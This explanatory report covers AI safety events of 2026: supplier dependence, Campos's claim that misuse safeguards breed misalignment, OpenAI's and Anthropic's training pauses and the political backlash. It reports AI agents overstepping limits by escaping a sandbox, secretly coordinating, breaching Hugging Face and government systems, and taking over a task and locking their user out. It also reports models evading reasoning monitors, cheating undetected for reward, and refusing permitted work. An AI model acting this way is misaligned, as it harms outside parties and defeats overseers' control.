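Organisations without a security team can hire one of OpenAI's approved partners. The partner uses the model on the customer's behalf within an agreed scope, but the customer gets no direct access. The customer therefore depends on both companies, and loses the use of the model if the partner loses its approval or falls out with OpenAI.

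Depending on a supplier is a problem for large customers too, because the supplier can change its rules or withdraw a model. US export controls had made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in June. If the attack on Hugging Face had come two weeks earlier, nobody could have used Fable 5 to investigate it, however good their credentials.

Talos proposes what it calls operational sovereignty, in which the organisation using a model decides what the model may do. A company can run an open-weight model on its own chips, but these are expensive and can take months to obtain. It can rent computers from a provider that adds no refusals, though such capacity is often scarce. Or it can keep using a hosted model and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model it controls. Talos also suggests that companies in the same industry could pay for a shared model, but they would have to agree on its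 rules, and they might all need it at once during a large attack.

For most companies, the third option seems the most practical because it costs less than replacing the hosted model and they can test it before an emergency. Hugging Face similarly advised defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. A backup model complements trusted access to a stronger one because the backup still works if the supplier refuses.

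### Could preventing misuse cause misalignment?

In November 2026, Simeon Campos raised a different objection, that safeguards against misuse can make a model act against its own users. Writing as simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, he called this a trade-off between misuse and misalignment. If he is right, a measure that keeps criminals from using a model also makes the model harder to control.

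The incident involved a swarm of AI agents and Campos's cofounder, known as Davidad. Campos says Davidad heard the "functional equivalent" of "Sorry Davidad, I'm afraid I can't do that", an allusion to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that disobeys an astronaut. Campos blames the agents' safeguards, but his argument does not include the instructions they were given or a record of what they did.

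The proposed mechanism starts with training against jailbreaks. A developer must teach a model to resist people who spend weeks disguising a forbidden request, as well as people who ask directly. Campos thinks a human mind could withstand such pressure only by becoming paranoid, and he expects something similar in a model. The model would come to treat anything near the forbidden subject, including honest work for its own user, as a possible attack. He describes the result as a kind of trauma, but the argument requires only that models behave this way, not that they have feelings.

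Campos also expects such training to encourage "Omohundro drives" toward self-protection and gaining resources. The researcher Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to do both. Campos suspects, less confidently, that separate classifiers could have this effect too. If a classifier ends an agent's run whenever it detects a suspicious request, the agent can finish its task only by avoiding the classifier.

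The first part of this mechanism is plausible, because refusal training does spread too far. Llama 2, for example, refused harmless questions that contained violent words. But an agent that wrongly declines a task leaves its user without help, which is different from working against the user or seeking power. An agent that takes control of a task to protect itself is dangerous. The claim that models will do this needs its own evidence beyond refusals.

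A single incident cannot show that the safeguards were responsible. The agents might instead have misread an instruction or passed an error from one to another. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the same agents on the same task many times, with and without the safeguards.

Campos points out that recent incidents have clustered around cybersecurity and tests of it. His theory predicts this, but cybersecurity tests would produce more incidents anyway, because developers give agents hacking tools and difficult targets in them. OpenAI's results do not fit the theory well. Astra refused more prohibited requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and stayed within its assigned task in tests where Sol went after the decoys. This is weak evidence against Campos, since the two models differ in many ways besides their safeguards.

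He would nevertheless prefer to remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including classifiers that end an agent's run, and help companies adopt AI for defence. For biological weapons, he would keep the classifiers but remove the refusal training. He accepts that unskilled attackers would gain access to more powerful tools, and he wants developers to run experiments before they decide.

One of his tests is to count how many recent serious cyberattacks used a developer's models. He suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic double its own figure to estimate the share for all closed models, and remove the safeguards trained into its models if the estimate exceeds half. Suppose Anthropic found that 30 of 100 attacks used Claude. The estimate would be 60, so Anthropic would remove the safeguards. But this count leaves out the attacks that the safeguards prevented. If there would have been 300 attacks without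 them, removing them would be a serious mistake, even though most of the 100 attacks that did happen used closed models.

Campos's other proposals would test the mechanism more directly. Researchers could give a model tasks ranging from cybersecurity to unrelated subjects, and measure whether it acts against the user more often as the tasks get closer to the forbidden area. Outsiders could run this experiment on public models. He also wants to compare models with weaker and stronger refusal training, each under classifiers of varying strictness. That would show whether the training or the classifier changes the behaviour, but only developers have all the versions needed.

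## Autumn 2026: pauses, the backlash and the pace of the frontier

Refusals and identity checks limit what people get from a finished model. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work on new models. Critics had complained since 2023 that safety slows progress, but they were mostly objecting to proposals that nobody had carried out. The 2026 pauses have known dates, so we can estimate how much they slowed the frontier, if at all.

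### The attack on Hugging Face

The first pauses followed the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of how well models can attack software. According to an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents got out of a poorly secured sandbox, communicated secretly through message boards, and broke into outside databases. The essay traces this behaviour to training. An agent that cheats undetected still gets the reward, so training reinforces both the cheating and the concealment.

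METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that OpenAI's models also got into computer systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments.

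### Which work stopped, and for how long

OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what else could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

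| Developer | What stopped | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the July attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Up to 39 days |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Summer, announced on 31 August | Several weeks |
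| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

The figure of 39 days is right only if the hold on the largest run began on 20 July, when OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. During the hold, OpenAI ran smaller training jobs to study how its models behaved. In mid-August, Mia Glaese, who leads its safety research, said the company was still "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

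OpenAI also delayed Astra, which had taken no part in the attack, because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its models over cyber concerns.

On 31 August, Anthropic announced its own pause in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It halted training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

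OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that work resumed 11 days later. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

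The last row of the table concerns access rather than pace. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had already built the model, but the public had to wait for its successor.

In February 2026, months before these pauses, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew the industry's best-known promise to pause. It had committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a company that stops alone gives up ground to rivals who may be less careful. The newsletter Transformer headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses", but two companies paused voluntarily within the next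 six months.

But a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. The summer's pauses lasted days or weeks and followed accidents the companies had caused themselves. These pauses do not show that either company would stop for six months over a worrying test result while its rivals carried on.

### The price of a delay

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. An earlier estimate, starting from April 2024, was about 15 points a year. A delay can hold back the best score by at most the yearly rate multiplied by the length of the delay.

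| Delay | Points lost at 14 a year, if all progress stops |
|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.4 |
| Two weeks | 0.5 |
| 39 days | 1.5 |
| Two months | 2.3 (2.5 at 15 a year) |
| Four months | 4.7 |

The real setback to the frontier was almost certainly smaller, because OpenAI went on with other research and its competitors kept training. It would also be hard to detect, because Epoch's 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's o1, 140.9 to 143.7, is wider than the progress lost in a complete two-month stop.

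Epoch's index shows no dip. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, slightly above the level of about 165 that the frontier would have reached by rising 14 points a year. However, GPT-6 Astra came out only days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, and OpenAI said the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. Any damage should therefore appear in later models.

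GPT-6.2 Astra was the first of those to reach the public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reported that Epoch placed it about level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. On OpenAI's own version of the index, he could not easily tell whether the model was on the previous trend or above it. Neither comparison suggests a large loss of capability, though a shortfall of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

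A delay can set a company back much more than it sets back the frontier. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead on Epoch's index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A leading developer delayed by two months can therefore lose first place in that time. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the pace of its rivals and of open-weight developers.

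Users could switch to those rivals, and models kept improving. By the time GPT-6.2 appeared, Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a programming test, compared with 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 56.3% for Fable 5.1, which was about two months old. Anthropic made that gain despite pausing some training during the summer.

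Open-weight models limit how long the leading American companies could hold back the frontier by themselves. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate from Mozilla that these models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. If every American company with a closed model paused for two months and the open-weight developers continued at the same speed, the frontier would stand still and the gap would shrink by about half. If the pause lasted a little more than four months, the open-weight models would catch up and the frontier would start moving again. The limit could be somewhat longer in practice, because some developers train their models on the outputs of closed ones and would have nothing new to copy.

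A pause interrupts work once, but some of OpenAI's new safeguards use computing power every day. Detectors check a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the work. The company estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips that monitored everything could therefore do about a sixth less work. The effect on the frontier is probably smaller, because OpenAI does not monitor everything and the pace of research is not exactly proportional to computing power. Over several years, monitoring could still delay research more than a two-week pause would.

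A delay will also sacrifice more progress if AI development accelerates. In November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #194* that many people had shortened their forecasts because of it, although he thought some had overreacted. If the index began to rise twice as fast, a two-month stop would leave it up to 4.7 points lower than it would otherwise have been. People who favour a pause would answer that such acceleration is what they fear.

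### Did safety work spoil GPT-6.2?

GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra on most of the tests OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it gained 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and nine percentage points on scientific work at a computer. Safeguards slightly complicated the comparison with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) noted that Fable's score on the professional test covered 113 of 122 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model had taken over.

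Many users disliked the new model anyway. Mowshowitz collected mostly negative reactions in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Every, a company with a 30-person team that tests new models on its own work, called it a step back for writing and found that it stopped too soon on long programming jobs. Nobody on the team who tried it switched back to it. Mathematicians and scientists were happier, and one user used it to finish a project after working on it for two months with another model. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with.

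Few of the people complaining blame safety. One person who used the model for mathematics found it "basically unusable at first" because it refused requests, but said an update soon fixed this. Mowshowitz blames the model's poor judgement. He thinks it is good at producing what an automated grader rewards and bad at working out what the user wanted. If he is right, the model needed more alignment work, because producing what a grader rewards instead of what the user asked for is a mild form of misalignment.

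Mowshowitz may be quick to see misalignment in an irritating product, because he believes that misaligned AI could kill everyone and he helps to direct money to causes he supports. Some evidence also supports the opposite explanation. According to the system card, OpenAI adjusted the limits on high-risk requests after it found that the models had become easier to jailbreak. Astra scored far better than Fable 5.2 on one test of work tasks, partly because it asked for permission before acting. An agent that often stops to ask could annoy the same users who complain that it gives up early.

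Safeguards did disrupt at least one customer's work. Simeon Campos based his theory about misuse training on an incident that began when his cofounder asked about reproducing an old software flaw for a security product they were building. In his account, which Mowshowitz reproduced, content filters shut down the lead agent in their swarm, and an agent running GPT-6.2 Astra then took over and locked the cofounder out of his main means of controlling it. The filters blocked legitimate work by mistake, and the takeover that followed disrupted it too, which filters are not supposed to cause.

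### Safety as a condition of using a model

OpenAI's pauses suggest that unsafe model behaviour can slow AI development, whereas critics blame safety measures. No law required the pauses, and no over-cautious filter caused them. OpenAI stopped training because its agents had broken out of their test environment in July and another model got online in September. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not keep to its assigned scope. In each case, the company had a capable model that it could not safely run or sell. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) similarly suggested that developers may have to slow down when their models behave in unexpected ways.

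By this argument, earlier spending on safety would have made OpenAI faster. The company says later tests indicate that its ordinary product safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing time of a training run, it would have to operate for about 195 days to use as much computing time as a 39-day stop. This estimate is rough because OpenAI used its chips for other work during the stop, and it leaves out the harm to Hugging Face and the cost of the investigation.

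The argument supports some safety measures much better than others. Secure sandboxes, monitoring and training a model to stay within its task all help a developer keep working. Refusing a student's question about viruses does nothing to keep an agent inside a sandbox, so anyone defending that refusal has to show that it prevents misuse.

The Breakthrough Journal essay also objects that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products released with reasonable safeguards, because the famous incidents all involved models in training or in tests designed to push them to their limits. It compares these incidents to failures on test flights, which engineers use to find out when a prototype fails. This is a good reason not to treat the July attack as a preview of what ChatGPT will do. But the attack was still a problem, because Hugging Face was not part of the test.

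The September escape came after OpenAI had tightened its controls. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

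Better test results may also make the newer models look safer than they are. Tom's Hardware reported that the share of misaligned outcomes on one of OpenAI's tests fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and the model sometimes recognised that it was being observed. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A developer that relies on those monitors to know when it can resume work therefore has weaker grounds for resuming.

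### The call for pacing and the backlash

The campaign to slow frontier AI development began inside the companies. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories endorsed finding ways to pace it. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. His posts had 173 million views by late September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). NDTV reported that Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, so he appears to have given up money by leaving.

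Four days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic adopted the first proposal without waiting for other companies. Altman promised to match it, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

All three men run companies that would be bound by any agreement on pace and could also gain from it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slows down, the company leading the market suffers less than one trying to catch up. But a company interested only in holding back its rivals would be unlikely to start by stopping its own largest training run, as OpenAI had done in the summer.

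Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, thought the warnings were sincere but the remedies dangerous. He argued that leading researchers share an almost religious belief that superintelligence is coming, which leads them to favour keeping AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. A ban on uncontrolled research, he wrote, would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of the technology to defend against its misuse. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model after the attack, which gives some support to his point about defence. But Amodei's essay did not propose such a ban, and putting outside evaluators inside companies would make them more transparent.

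The Breakthrough Journal article describes its writers as long-standing supporters of technological progress with no special expertise in AI. They dislike "p(doom)", the practice of stating a probability that AI will cause catastrophe. They also consider misalignment an incoherent idea, since people call a model misaligned both when it obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys instructions by hacking a website. The first case is usually called misuse, which removes much of the contradiction. They argue more convincingly that talk of extinction distracts people from more familiar dangers. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions would not count as extinction, but governments should still try to prevent it. They accept that AI brings real risks that governments need to deal with.

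Max von Thun made a more moderate charge of regulatory capture than Andreessen had in 2023. He directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views about safety, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors and should not be allowed to form a "safety cartel". His concern applies to Amodei's second step, because competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to release products more slowly. Von Thun wants public authorities to set the rules instead, and cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general models to test them and report serious incidents.

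Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of the calls for pacing "very suspicious", because Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American ones on price. She also believed the companies' safety concerns were real. The calls also followed the attack on Hugging Face, so their timing is consistent with either a commercial motive or safety concerns.

Tyler Johnston made the reverse accusation, that the AI industry was promoting the backlash against safety. He collected more than 10,000 posts from Twitter, identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI, and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a doomer cult, and another was that AI safety is connected with the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to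 the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups such as Leading the Future.

Johnston defends the people under attack, and his evidence that their opponents have industry ties is stronger than his evidence of a coordinated campaign. A resignation that drew 173 million views would have provoked many replies even if nobody had organised them, and a search for hostile posts will turn up the most hostile accounts. Proving coordination would require evidence of payments, instructions or shared drafts. Johnston also found that people with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, including some on the left who consider safety fears hype. He acknowledges, too, that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI.

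### Trump and the White House accord

Donald Trump publicly sided with the critics. In September he called the fear of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's post in favour of "Americanism, not effective altruism". The Associated Press reported that on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI.

The same day he signed a White House accord on superintelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not limit training or require any company to delay a release, so it slows frontier development only if an auditor finds a problem and the company chooses to stop. The accord is close to Amodei's first step but does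 not include his second.

Pressure for firmer measures continued into late November. Mowshowitz described Trump in mid-November as still open to guardrails, and reported two weeks later that some joint guardrails were coming and that senators were calling for action.

Any agreement on pace would need a way to measure it. In November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved during pre-training, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed using the figures to pace development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Developers can measure it before they turn a model into a product, which would give earlier warning than Epoch's index. But it would not reflect progress from reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI had paused in 2026, so a company could report no change in perplexity while its models became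 much more capable.
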